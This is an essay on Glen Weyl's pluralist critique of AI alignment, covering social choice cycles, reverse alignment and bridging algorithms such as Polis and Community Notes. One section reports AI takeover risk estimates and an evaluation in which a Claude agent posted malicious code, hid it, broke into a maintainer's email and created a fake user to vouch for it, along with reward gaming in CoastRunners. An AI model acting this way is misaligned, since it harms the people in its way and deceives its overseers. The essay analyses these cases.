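# Glen Weyl on AI alignment as a collective, pluralistic problem

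## Weyl's pluralism and the alignment problem

E. Glen Weyl, an American economist at Microsoft Research, argues that no single account of human values should govern artificial intelligence. He wants the communities people belong to (churches, unions, cities, professions) to shape it, and to agree on whatever they have to share. The argument is relevant to AI alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with chosen goals, intentions or values. Weyl came to the subject after a first career designing markets and voting rules.

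### From markets to groups

Weyl finished his doctorate in economics at Princeton in 2008, a year after his first degree, and worked at Harvard and the University of Chicago before joining Microsoft. His field was mechanism design, the branch of economics that tries to write rules for markets and votes so that people pursuing their own interests still reach a good result for everyone. He helped invent quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel about an issue. In 2018 he and the law professor Eric Posner published *Radical Markets*, a book of proposals for remaking property and democracy. That year he also founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, a nonprofit that, according to his website, experiments with new ways to vote, deliberate, manage property and protect data. In August 2026 the foundation held a discussion of "reverse alignment", the redesign of institutions, norms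 and skills so that society can use AI safely and share its benefits. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* thanks Weyl for proposing the agenda.

Weyl's early designs treated people as separate individuals. Quadratic voting assumes that each voter considers only their own interest. In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) explained that people who are close care about one another's interests, so the rule can skew the result in favour of a close-knit group. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and a collaborator of Weyl's, wrote in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024) that Weyl had moved from a perspective much closer to standard economics towards designs built around the connections between people.

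That change led to a second book, *Plurality* (2024), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. It sets out a programme of technology that Weyl and Tang place between techno-libertarianism and centralised AI governance, and much of it draws on Taiwan's experience. Volunteers helped to write the book openly on GitHub, and Weyl and Tang released it into the public domain. Its *What is ⿻?* (the overlapping squares are the book's emblem) briefly defines Plurality as "technology for collaboration across social difference". The underlying social philosophy is pluralism, with a small p. Weyl distinguishes the two words because he thinks other technological programmes also carry political values and usually leave them unstated.

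Weyl founded and leads the Plural Technology Collaboratory at Microsoft Research. He also chairs the Plurality Institute, a research network, according to his staff profile, Microsoft Research's *E. Glen Weyl*. The Collaboratory's aims, listed in Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, include AI that represents the full range of relevant perspectives and shows where communities agree and differ. Its outside partners include the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops and tests ways for the public to influence AI.

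Weyl works for Microsoft, one of the largest AI companies, and some of his proposals involve its business. Weyl, Thorburn and de Keulenaar (2025) described a social media system in which communities pay subscriptions to raise the ranking of content they value, and they discussed LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, as one place to apply it. His employer is relevant to the question of who runs such systems, though it doesn't count against his philosophy.

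### The two questions inside alignment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, divided the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. His example of failure is an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. The normative part is deciding which values a system ought to have and who has the right to choose them.

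Suppose a bus driver asks a chatbot whether her city should run buses on Sundays. Her congregation keeps Sunday as a day of rest and wants the answer to start from that. Her labour union wants Sunday shifts to be voluntary and better paid. The city government wants her to hear about the hospital cleaners who can't get to work without a bus, and about the budget. An engineer who solved the technical problem, so that the chatbot always followed its instructions, would still have to decide which of these answers it should give.

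Much research has left this difficulty aside. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) noted in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most technical discussion of alignment concerns one person and one agent, and called for serious thought about "social value alignment" as well. Even with a single user, such as the bus driver, the second question may take more than finding out what she wants, because she belongs to all three groups.

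The two questions are separate but not independent. Gabriel doubted what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then load whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning, the method he concentrated on, trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, which fits most easily with moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It fits less well with rights and prohibitions, such as the congregation's rule about Sunday, which are meant to hold however much benefit breaking them would bring elsewhere. A system built to maximise a total would tend to weigh the day of rest against the wages and the bus fares, and so would have favoured the city's way of thinking before anyone chose a value. Gabriel offered this as a likelihood, and he wrote before companies began steering chatbots with long written rules in ordinary language,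 which can at least state a prohibition.

On the second question, Gabriel and Weyl start from similar positions. Gabriel held that the task is to find a fair way to select principles for people who reasonably disagree. This is because even someone who had found the true moral theory could not count on persuading everyone else, and building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it. The fair procedures he considered start from free and equal persons. Weyl adds that groups should count as well, a claim most liberal philosophers would resist.

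### What Weyl means by pluralism

Weyl defines pluralism as a social philosophy that recognises diverse social groups and fosters their flourishing and the cooperation between them. He gives it an institutional side, about power, and an epistemic side, about knowledge.

Weyl's institutional pluralism opposes two views he calls "monist". One takes the isolated individual as the basic unit and treats groups as vehicles for individual interests. The other puts a single whole at the centre, either the nation state or humanity. Weyl holds that groups matter in themselves and that no one group is central. Existing institutions partly work this way. The United States represents its people in Congress both by population and by state, and Belgium balances power between language communities. Weyl concedes that many of his political friends dislike such arrangements and would prefer one person, one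 vote throughout. He replies that nearly all of them, when pressed, also want protections for minorities, so they are already pluralists of a sort.

The epistemic side of Weyl's pluralism is the claim that no single rational method can pick out the best social order. His best example comes from his own profession, economics, where specialists in public finance essentially rule out market power and specialists in industrial organisation rule out inequality, so the two branches rest on contradictory premises. Attempts to join fields usually produce a new field alongside the old ones, as happened with behavioural economics. Weyl, a former Esperanto enthusiast, says much the same of languages. For the bus driver's chatbot, this means that a cost-benefit analysis of Sunday service is one body of knowledge among several. The union's experience of what split shifts do to a family is another, and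 it counts as knowledge even if nobody has converted it into money.

### The five principles

Weyl condensed all this into five principles, meant to apply to both institutions and ideas. He published them in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT was released, so applying them to a chatbot is an inference from what he wrote.

The first is recognition, the idea that a group has a standing beyond the sum of its members. A chatbot that respected it would report the position the union reached by its own procedures, not an average of what individual drivers say online. The second is subsidiarity, the idea that matters that mainly concern one group belong to that group, while wider bodies deal mostly with the relations between groups. The congregation decides when to hold its services, and a chatbot should not recommend a more efficient hour. But whether buses run past the church during the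 service also concerns the other groups.

Neutrality requires rules for dealings between groups that all of them can roughly accept as favouring nobody. Weyl calls finding such rules the central task. It is hard because a rule can look neutral and still suit one group more than another. Suppose the congregation has 200 members, the union 3,000 and the city 400,000 residents, ignoring overlaps. If weight follows numbers, the congregation gets about 0.05 per cent of the total. If each body counts equally, it gets a third. Weyl discusses a compromise that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, which gives each delegation a weight equal to the square root of the population it represents. The congregation then gets about 2 per cent, the union 8 and the city 90. Penrose derived the rule from the way independent votes tend to cancel out, but Weyl points out that real votes are rarely independent.

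The fourth principle, cooperation across diversity, is the most important to his later proposals. It holds that actions and views deserve greater credence when they win assent across different groups, even if the number of people assenting stays the same. If sixty drivers back one Sunday bus timetable, and twenty drivers, twenty churchgoers and twenty hospital workers back another, Weyl would give the second more weight. His first argument starts from the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that a majority of many voters is very likely to be right if each is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently. Members of one group tend to make the same mistakes, so the judgments of sixty members provide less information than those of sixty people from scattered backgrounds. Weyl adds six more arguments, from fields as different as network security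 and James Madison's defence of checks and balances, and acknowledges that these are sketches without a full formal analysis. The statistical argument is a good one where there is a fact to get right, such as how many people would ride the bus, but it helps much less with questions such as whether Sunday is holy.

The last principle is adaptation, which means that the list of recognised groups has to change as society does. Lebanon, one of Weyl's examples of a plural constitution, divides offices by religious community, and such arrangements tend to treat the communities as permanent. If the city's Sunday passengers formed an association, a chatbot that recognised only the congregation, the union and the city government would leave out the people with the most at stake. Weyl expects that perhaps a majority of pluralists, especially conservative ones, would reject this principle, but he regards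 it as necessary if pluralism is to survive against more dynamic rivals.

### Relativism, fixed identities and individualism

Weyl adds three qualifications to pluralism to distance himself from some views associated with it. He wants the set of groups to evolve, each group to answer to its members, and groups to seek rough consensus on common goals.

The last of these is his answer to relativism. Weyl wants the congregation, the union and the city to agree on a timetable, whereas a relativist could stop at giving each of them a chatbot that tells it that it is right. His fourth principle also commits him to saying that some views deserve more credence than others, which a thorough relativist can't say. His pluralism is harder to distinguish from relativism in his account of knowledge, where he suggests replacing the search for a single ultimate truth with something like an ecology of coexisting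 fields. He never quite explains what happens when two fields disagree about a fact.

Weyl and his co-authors draw on the sociologist Georg Simmel to argue against treating identities as fixed. According to Plurality's *Connected Society*, Simmel held that people work with one circle, worship with another and support political causes with a third, and that the more circles a person belongs to, the less likely anyone else is to share the same combination. New circles keep forming, and none fits neatly inside another. Plurality's *Living in a ⿻ World* gives an example: about 6 per cent of the world's Catholics live in the United States, and about 23 per cent of Americans are Catholic, so each group is a minority within the other. On this view, nobody could assign the bus driver to a single group and give her that group's answer.

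Simmel also supplies the reply to individualism. The driver's individuality is real, but it comes from her particular combination of church, union and city, so a chatbot that stripped those away to find her "own" preferences would remove much of what it was looking for. Weyl does not put the group above the person, however. He writes that groups must be accountable to the individuals in them "without putting those individuals above the groups in fundamental significance". This balance is hard to hold, and the essay gives no rule for when the driver thinks her union is wrong. Gabriel is firmer and would build limits into the technology against oppressive practices, even practices that a society widely supports, while Weyl relies mainly on self-government within each group.

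By July 2026 the idea was specific enough for engineers to try to build. Weyl wrote *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* with James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, and Chris White, who directs the Microsoft laboratory that houses Weyl's group. They proposed communal models, AI models that present an issue from the viewpoints of the groups a user belongs to, such as a congregation, a labour union or a municipality. Such a model would tell the bus driver where her three communities agree about Sunday service, where they disagree and why. That is a good answer for someone making up her mind, but it is less help to a transport official who asks the same chatbot to write the timetable, because the official has to decide whether a bus runs on Sunday.

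Someone must also decide whether these three groups are the relevant ones and who speaks for each. In the 2022 essay, Weyl raised a version of this worry about his own position: people with technical knowledge could design protocols that look neutral but serve the designers' interests. He was "cautiously optimistic" that future research would find a small class of protocols that work well under many different assumptions, which would leave designers little room to tilt the result.

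## The case against a single set of human values

Weyl was worried about who designs AI before he wrote the 2022 essay. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology* in WIRED. As its title says, the article treats AI as an ideology, which means a country can refuse to race for superhuman AI without giving up computers. Weyl and Lanier were replying to a view then common in technology and foreign policy circles, that China would win this race because it could collect data freely and direct resources centrally, and that the West could therefore no longer keep its attachment to privacy.

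Since then Weyl and various co-authors have argued for three premises that together make a case against aligning AI to one set of human values. The first is that intelligence is social. The second is that values and ways of knowing belong to many communities, and nobody can merge them without losing something. The third is that whoever writes a single standard for everyone therefore gains power over everyone.

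### Intelligence as something groups have

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) contains the fullest statement of the social premise. Weyl and his six co-authors wrote that they disagreed on many things, so the paper is only a rough guide to his own views. They criticised "actually existing AI", the programme they saw at OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook, which aimed to build machines that match and then beat people, and that work without them. In practice, they argued, this programme also put capital and decisions in the hands of a few engineers.

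They drew on prehistory and computing to argue against the idea of a mind that works alone. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly where they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering together. These humans already had modern brains, so the institutions must have made much of the difference. In computing, recording one student's preferences over every possible semester timetable can take more storage than all the computers on the planet have. Any system with large goals will therefore run short of capacity, and will usually do better by consulting others than by working everything out alone.

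Weyl put the point more boldly in a talk at Harvard in November 2025, saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can do things no individual can. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* gives his example of kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement, in which factory workers received carefully chosen information about the wider production process so they could improve their own step. The abstract in Harvard Law School's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025) says the aim is for people, machines and the environment to become one "collectively self-aware global superintelligence". Two weeks after the Harvard talk, Weyl told an audience in New York that "we are the superintelligence", according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says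 Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*.

This is persuasive as history, but it is a poorer guide to what machines can do, because a model trained on the written record of human culture takes in much of that collective memory and can then work by itself. Siddarth and colleagues had said that the commitment to autonomy rested on "a fundamental misunderstanding of intelligence". Intelligence may well have social origins, but engineers are still building systems that need people less and less. In July 2026 Weyl and colleagues wrote that AI's raw capability was advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it, and that models had begun to help build their successors.

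### What a merger would lose

The second premise is that values and ways of knowing are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. Weyl argued this in 2022 using religions and languages as examples. Founders of new faiths have often tried to unite the old ones, but at best they have added another faith. He asked what it could mean for a religion to include all past religions without being an alternative to them. Designing an ideal language is similarly difficult. Any measure of a good language leaves out most of what matters, such as how easy it is to pronounce or remember. Even with a perfect measure, computing the best language would be nearly impossible. And since the best language depends on where and why people use it, there would probably be several.

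Weyl's most direct statement on alignment is in the same essay. He wrote that the most prominent vision of AI would replace "the messiness of plural cooperation" with optimisation towards ends "aligned" (his quotation marks) to human desires. He connected this with coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. Weyl called the whole vision "profoundly centralizing and monistic".

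Weyl wrote that it is hard to imagine what a coherent attempt at grand unity would look like, but he was discussing religions, languages and academic fields. He did not call a single set of values for AI incoherent, though this is a natural inference from the passage, since he thinks religions and academic fields carry values with them.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without Weyl. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to utility functions, which put a number on how much someone wants each outcome, partly because human values may not be measurable on a common scale. *Societal and technological progress* rejects the assumption that reasonable people would converge on the same values, and borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a society as a patchwork quilt.

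It is unclear who holds the view that all these people reject. When *Noema* magazine put much the same complaint to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on alignment, he replied in its *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single universal set of values to put into the machine. Russell proposes machines that stay uncertain about their goals and keep checking with people. Siddarth and colleagues gave him credit for this, but wanted to go further and let people be uncertain about their goals too, and learn from one another. Even Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would act on people's extrapolated wishes where those wishes agree.

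Few people defend a single standard of human values in its pure form. It persists in practice because a company that gives everyone the same chatbot has to give it some default behaviour, whatever its researchers believe about ethics.

### Power for whoever writes the standard

Siddarth and colleagues argued that centralised systems turn their designers' narrow set of values into rules for everyone else. Their example was Microsoft, which employed some of them. In a single year it had invested $1 billion through OpenAI in GPT-3, an early large language model, with a staff of about 150, or nearly $7 million per employee. They estimated that the Soviet Union's investment in 1975, divided by the number of employees at its planning agency, gave roughly the same ratio. They then rewrote OpenAI's mission statement, replacing artificial general intelligence with "universal central planning".

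The comparison is unflattering but useful because it separates two complaints about planners: that nobody gave them the right to decide for everyone, and that they decide badly because they can't see local conditions. A single standard for AI could likewise be illegitimate, harmful in practice, or both, even if it is logically possible. The claim that such a standard is logically impossible is much stronger, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, can help test it.

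### A vote that goes round in a circle

Suppose the bus driver asks her chatbot how drivers could all call in sick to stop the Sunday buses. The company behind the chatbot can have it refuse, answer with warnings, or answer fully, and the company asks her three communities to rank these behaviours.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City government | Refuse | Answer with warnings | Answer fully |
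| Congregation | Answer with warnings | Answer fully | Refuse |
| Union | Answer fully | Refuse | Answer with warnings |

The city wants the buses to run. The congregation sympathises with drivers who want their Sundays back, but wants the hospital mentioned too. The union wants the chatbot to give its members the whole answer. If it won't, the union would rather it said nothing and left drivers to ask the union's lawyers than scared them off with warnings.

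Two of the three groups prefer refusing to answering with warnings (the city and the union), two prefer warnings to a full answer (the city and the congregation), and two prefer a full answer to refusing (the congregation and the union). Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever behaviour the company picks, two of the three groups would rather have another.

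None of this is Weyl's argument. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same book as the jury theorem that Weyl uses. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can always give a consistent result if it also respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and lets no single voter dictate the outcome.

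The cycle shows that majority voting can fail to find a standard to which no majority prefers something else. A single standard is still possible, since the city could write a coherent one by itself. The failure also requires an unusual pattern of disagreement. The three behaviours run along a scale from less help to more, and the union's first and second choices are at opposite ends. If the union had put warnings second, warnings would have beaten both alternatives. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majorities don't cycle when everyone has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they lie from it. Many arguments about how cautious a chatbot should be probably fit this pattern, but an argument about worship, wages and hospital transport all at once is less likely to fit on one scale.

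The cycle supports the charge of illegitimacy much more strongly. Suppose the company holds two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. If the first round is between refusing and warnings, refusing wins and then loses to a full answer. If it is between warnings and a full answer, warnings win and then lose to refusing. If it is between a full answer and refusing, the full answer wins and then loses to warnings. The option held back for the second round always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result, even though everyone votes freely.

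Weyl could answer with quadratic voting, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover because it counts strength of feeling. If the union cared far more than the others, it could use more of its votes and decide the outcome. But quadratic voting needs a common unit for strength of feeling, which is awkward for Weyl because he thinks values have no common measure. Someone would also have to decide how many of those units a congregation of 200 should get.

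### Limits that everyone accepts

A few shared limits avoid the problem if everyone really does share them. Suppose every group thinks that disabling a bus's brakes is worse than organising a sick-out, and that a sick-out is worse than writing to the newspaper. Then every group also thinks that disabling the brakes is worse than writing to the newspaper, so unanimous judgments can't form a circle. All three communities can agree to forbid the chatbot to explain how to disable the brakes.

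Disputed limits are different, because a limit that seems modest can decide the outcome. In the example, a rule that the chatbot must never refuse a lawful question removes refusal as an option, and warnings then win by two to one. A ban on preachy warnings would make the full answer win, and a ban on full answers would make refusal win.

Siddarth and colleagues accepted a similar limit. They wanted technology to serve the variety of human goals "inside the boundaries of a human rights framework". Google DeepMind (2020) argued for such a framework on the grounds that human rights have wide international support in practice and that African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer justifications for them. So Weyl's co-authored case against a single set of values still allows a thin universal standard, with a lot of room inside it for different goals. That makes the position more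 plausible, but it doesn't settle the bus driver's question, because a driver's right to strike and a patient's right to health care are both human rights.

Some questions inside the limits may not need a common answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises pluralistic alignment, the research on making AI reflect or serve people whose values differ, for mostly gathering a group's preferences and reducing them to one choice. It favours having authority over AI come from many sources, each with its own character. That would suit a chatbot that helps the congregation plan its services, since no other group needs to agree. A sick-out that stops buses across the city is harder to leave to separate groups, because it affects many of them at once.

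### When the system does not obey

These arguments concern whose values an AI system should follow, but a system may not follow anybody's. An engineer can worry about that without defining what is good, because the problem arises whenever someone gives a system a task and it pursues something else.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), gave a stark version of this worry in Toronto in November 2026, warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. He told the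 podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These figures are one expert's judgment and can't be checked against past takeovers.

Training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and models learn to game the score, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an example that Christiano took from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. An agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. Even if the congregation, the union and the city had agreed on every line of a standard for that agent, their agreement would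 not have stopped it.

Weyl came closest to answering the warning a year before it was made, in the Harvard talk. He said that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because "they don't have the feedback to maintain homeostasis", the self-correction that keeps a body at a steady temperature. Siddarth and colleagues had made a similar argument from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. They thought this problem was worst in autonomous systems with ambitious goals and few constraints, and that limited systems closely tied into social life leave less room for it. If so, laboratories that pursue autonomy create much of the danger they warn about.

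This is partly right, since a tool that can do little without people can't take over from them. But it is less convincing as an account of what goes wrong in current systems. Christiano's method trains on human feedback, and the gaming still happens. The Claude agent got direct feedback when a person objected, and it treated that person as an obstacle. Siddarth and colleagues themselves wrote that Facebook's pursuit of engagement helped to fuel a genocide in Myanmar. Facebook was getting feedback from its users all day, but it was measuring the wrong thing.

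Weyl could answer that he means participation in institutions that can change or stop a system, not just clicks and ratings. That is a better answer, but fake users are a particular problem for it. His principle of cooperation across diversity rewards assent from different groups, and an AI could fake that assent by inventing people. In July 2026, Weyl and colleagues addressed this danger by proposing credentials that would let someone prove they are a real and unique human without revealing a name, and systems in which two trusted friends can vouch for a newcomer. Such credentials would make fake users harder to create, but would be less effective against an agent that breaks into real people's accounts. Someone would also still have to solve the technical problem of why a system cleverer than its overseers would keep accepting their corrections.

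### Reverse alignment

In that July 2026 essay, Weyl and colleagues wrote that the field of alignment has "rightly focused" on making systems pursue goals compatible with human values, but they called alignment "a two-sided problem". They named the neglected side reverse alignment, which means getting society ready for AI. They opened with an example from a month earlier, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models and the company switched the models off for every customer within hours.

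Weyl and colleagues mainly claim that even a perfectly aligned system can do serious harm in a society unready for it. Their best example is the law. Building a case against someone used to take effort, which prevented many of the flimsiest and most vindictive prosecutions. AI makes investigation and enforcement much easier, mostly for the executive branch. An official could pursue a thousand critics with a system that followed instructions exactly, so making systems more obedient would not help those critics. Weyl and colleagues propose permanent audit trails for AI-assisted government decisions, and public legal models that let ordinary citizens contest those decisions. They make similar arguments about work, which companies may reorganise faster than people can retrain, and about verification, since AI can produce text and code faster than people can check them.

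This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks safety is only a matter of obedience, but its timescale makes it a weaker answer to Christiano. The essay compares the task to the adjustments that followed industrialisation and electrification, which took decades, while Christiano is worried about the next three years. Its twelve "grand challenges" range from identity and privacy to education and job transitions, and none of them is about keeping control of a system more capable than its overseers. The two programmes do overlap, though, because some of what Christiano wants also depends on institutions. He told Patel that governance was probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong, and according to Wells he hopes that governments will slow development down.

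In 2021, Weyl and his co-authors placed alignment research among several efforts to soften a flawed programme. They called some of this work crucial for as long as the programme kept its power, but compared it to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France and warned that it might make the programme more respectable. The later essay's phrase "rightly focused" is much more favourable. Weyl's position on whose values should count has changed much less, if at all. The phrase "goals compatible with human values" does not commit him to one list, and the same essay proposes communal models, which start from a user's own groups. The more favourable wording about alignment may also be partly a compromise, since the essay had three authors and a supporting coalition of 23 people, who used AI to help them reach a shared view.

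In 2021 the demand was for developers to bring their work into line with social norms, law and politics. By 2026 the demand was also for the norms and laws to change. Some of Weyl's allies wonder, as a pluralist might, why congregations and unions should remake themselves for a technology they never asked for. When RadicalxChange discussed reverse alignment in August 2026, a persistent minority wanted ways of organising that don't depend on advanced computing. Several of the small groups also separately raised the problem of how to keep an AI agent faithful to what a person actually thinks when it negotiates or deliberates on their behalf, and nobody had a full answer.

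## Finding agreement across divided groups

If no single standard should govern AI, the congregation, the union and the city need another way to settle the matters they share. Weyl prefers bridging, which ranks statements or content by support across groups that usually disagree, rather than by total support. Software can calculate this ranking, and so can apply his principle of cooperation across diversity.

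### Why unlike people count for more

Weyl argues that members of one group tend to make the same mistakes. A standard statistical formula, which is not in his essay, can illustrate this. Suppose the city asks 100 drivers from one depot how many passengers a Sunday bus would carry, and averages their answers.

If the errors of any two among n people have a correlation of ρ (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical), their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

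n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the 100 drivers count as 100/50.5, or about 2 independent people. If churchgoers replace half of them, with the same correlation inside each group but none between the groups, each group of 50 counts as 50/25.5, so together they count as about 3.9. This nearly doubles the information with the same number of people. Adding more drivers would hardly help, because at this correlation even a million of them count as no more than 2.

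The same reasoning would also give extra weight to people who know more. If hospital cleaners understand Sunday travel better than anyone, their estimates deserve extra weight even though they are a single group. Weyl accepts this logic but prefers to correct for correlation, because he thinks people could broadly agree about who tends to think alike, but much less about who is best informed. That seems right for churches and political parties, though his approach means setting aside some expertise.

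Weyl reaches a similar conclusion from quadratic voting. Each voter gets a budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so 1 vote takes 1 credit, 2 take 4 and 3 take 9. Each extra vote takes more credits than the last, which encourages people to save their votes for what they care about most. The system also favours broad support. If 1,000 people use 1 credit each, they get 1,000 votes, and one person would need a million credits to match them.

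This arithmetic gives too much weight to groups of friends. Suppose ten drivers would each buy 2 votes for a free Sunday. If each of them cares about the other nine Sundays as much as their own, each has ten times as much at stake and would buy 20 votes, given enough credits. The depot's total rises from 20 votes to 200, although the same ten people get the same ten Sundays. Weyl would therefore discount support from socially close voters, using a method he takes from Buterin that shrinks the bonus people get for acting together. In the extreme case, two friends who spend 4 credits each would get about 2.8 votes between them, the same as one person who spent 8, while two strangers would get the full 4.

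### Polis, from statements to consensus

The best-known bridging tool is Polis, open-source software for public consultations. It became famous in Taiwan after the 2014 Sunflower Movement, when protesters occupied the parliament over a trade deal with China. Civic hackers then used Polis in vTaiwan, a consultation platform that Audrey Tang helped create.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff 2026) describes how a consultation works. The convener, often a government, starts with short statements, such as "Sunday shifts should be voluntary". Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It finds the two dimensions that capture most of the variation in the votes, and uses them to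 draw a map on which people who vote alike are close together. Then it divides the map into two to five opinion groups, without anyone having to declare a party or a religion.

Polis finds consensus by estimating the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplying the shares. For example, two groups of 70 and 30 people might consider two statements. Statement A is that the city should run a full weekday service on Sundays, and statement B is that it should run an hourly bus to the hospital.

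| Statement | Supporters among the 70 | Supporters among the 30 | Total support | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full service | 66 (94%) | 3 (10%) | 69 | 0.09 |
| B: hospital bus | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60 | 0.36 |

A wins on total support, but B wins by a wide margin on the product. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains that even one small group can keep a statement from scoring well if its members are united against it. Each member of a small group also has more influence. One extra supporter of B among the 30 would raise its score by 0.020, compared with 0.009 for one among the 70. Tang, in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, defends this extra influence, arguing that small, coherent groups are harder to reach and add more information that nobody else has.

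Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) admit in *Prosocial Media* that the product is "largely ad hoc". The correlation formula suggests a milder adjustment. At ρ = 0.5, it counts the groups of 70 and 30 as 1.97 and 1.94 independent people, so they deserve nearly equal weight. B then beats A by a modest margin, 60 per cent to about 53.

Tang's main example is Taiwan's 2015 consultation about Uber. According to Tang, who helped run it, the consultation produced a set of ideas after three weeks that left everyone slightly happier and nobody very unhappy, and the agreed principles became law. Gelauff notes that the process used several tools, so it is hard to tell how much Polis contributed to the result.

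### Agreement that people know about

A popular statement does little good if people don't learn that others support it. Weyl wants these systems to create common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Weyl and colleagues give the example of people from around the world who all speak English but can't use it to talk to one another until they find out that the others speak it too. Similarly, the congregation and the union might both want a hospital bus but keep fighting because each assumes the other opposes it.

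Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here* (2025) reports a more serious case from his talk in New York, in which people badly misjudge how far their political opponents tolerate violence. People can correct such a mistake without changing their values. Tang says something similar happened in Taiwan's debate about same-sex marriage, where one side was talking about the rights of two individuals and the other about ties between two families. Once both sides knew this, Taiwan could legalise the marriages without imposing the family ties.

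### Community Notes

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, a feature of X that began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes adding context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes. Until February 2022, a note's status depended on the share of raters who found it helpful, and raters tended to favour their own side.

The replacement does without fixed groups. As *Birdwatch* (2022) explains, it works across a continuous range of viewpoints, which it infers from how people have rated notes before. In simplified form, it models each rating as a sum:

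rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from being on the same side. Suppose 90 left-leaning raters give a note 1 and 10 right-leaning raters give it 0, so its average is 0.9. If the two sides have positions of +1 and −1, and we ignore the overall average and leniency, the equation fits these ratings with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a note position of 0.5. More left-leaning raters giving the note 1 would not change its helpfulness. Another note, which 80 per cent of each side like, gets a helpfulness of 0.8 and ranks higher.

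The change seems to have affected how people rate. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors split less cleanly into two camps afterwards. A score measuring this split fell from 0.74 to 0.65, and the pattern held among people active in both periods. However, the negative share of contributors' interactions with one another rose from 32 to 39 per cent. Independent judges rated the later notes higher on average, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference could easily be chance. X made the change for everyone at once, so other events on the platform may also explain some of the results.

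The evidence that notes slow the spread of a post once they appear is stronger. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts in 2023 and compared those that received a note with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 46 per cent after the note appeared. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6 per cent, because much of the sharing had already happened. When Weyl and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that notes "roughly halve resharing", they were using the more favourable of these two figures. Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before a note appears, whereas half of a post's reposts come within about 6 hours.

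Most notes never appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 9.4 per cent of notes written between January 2024 and June 2026 had a "helpful" rating, while 87.1 per cent still had the label "needs more ratings". The helpful share has been falling since May 2024. A note that does appear can also disappear if later ratings lower its score (*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 2026).

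Some of the hidden notes are surely bad, so 87 per cent overstates the failure rate. The differences between topics are more worrying. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about scams easily win support from both sides, since both recognise a fraud, while the words most typical of partisan notes included political terms from Serbia and France. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that some researchers think the method can't moderate the most polarised content, perhaps by design. An AI company that used bridging to settle disputed answers should expect the same problem, with plenty of agreement about fake cryptocurrency giveaways and much less about polarised political questions.

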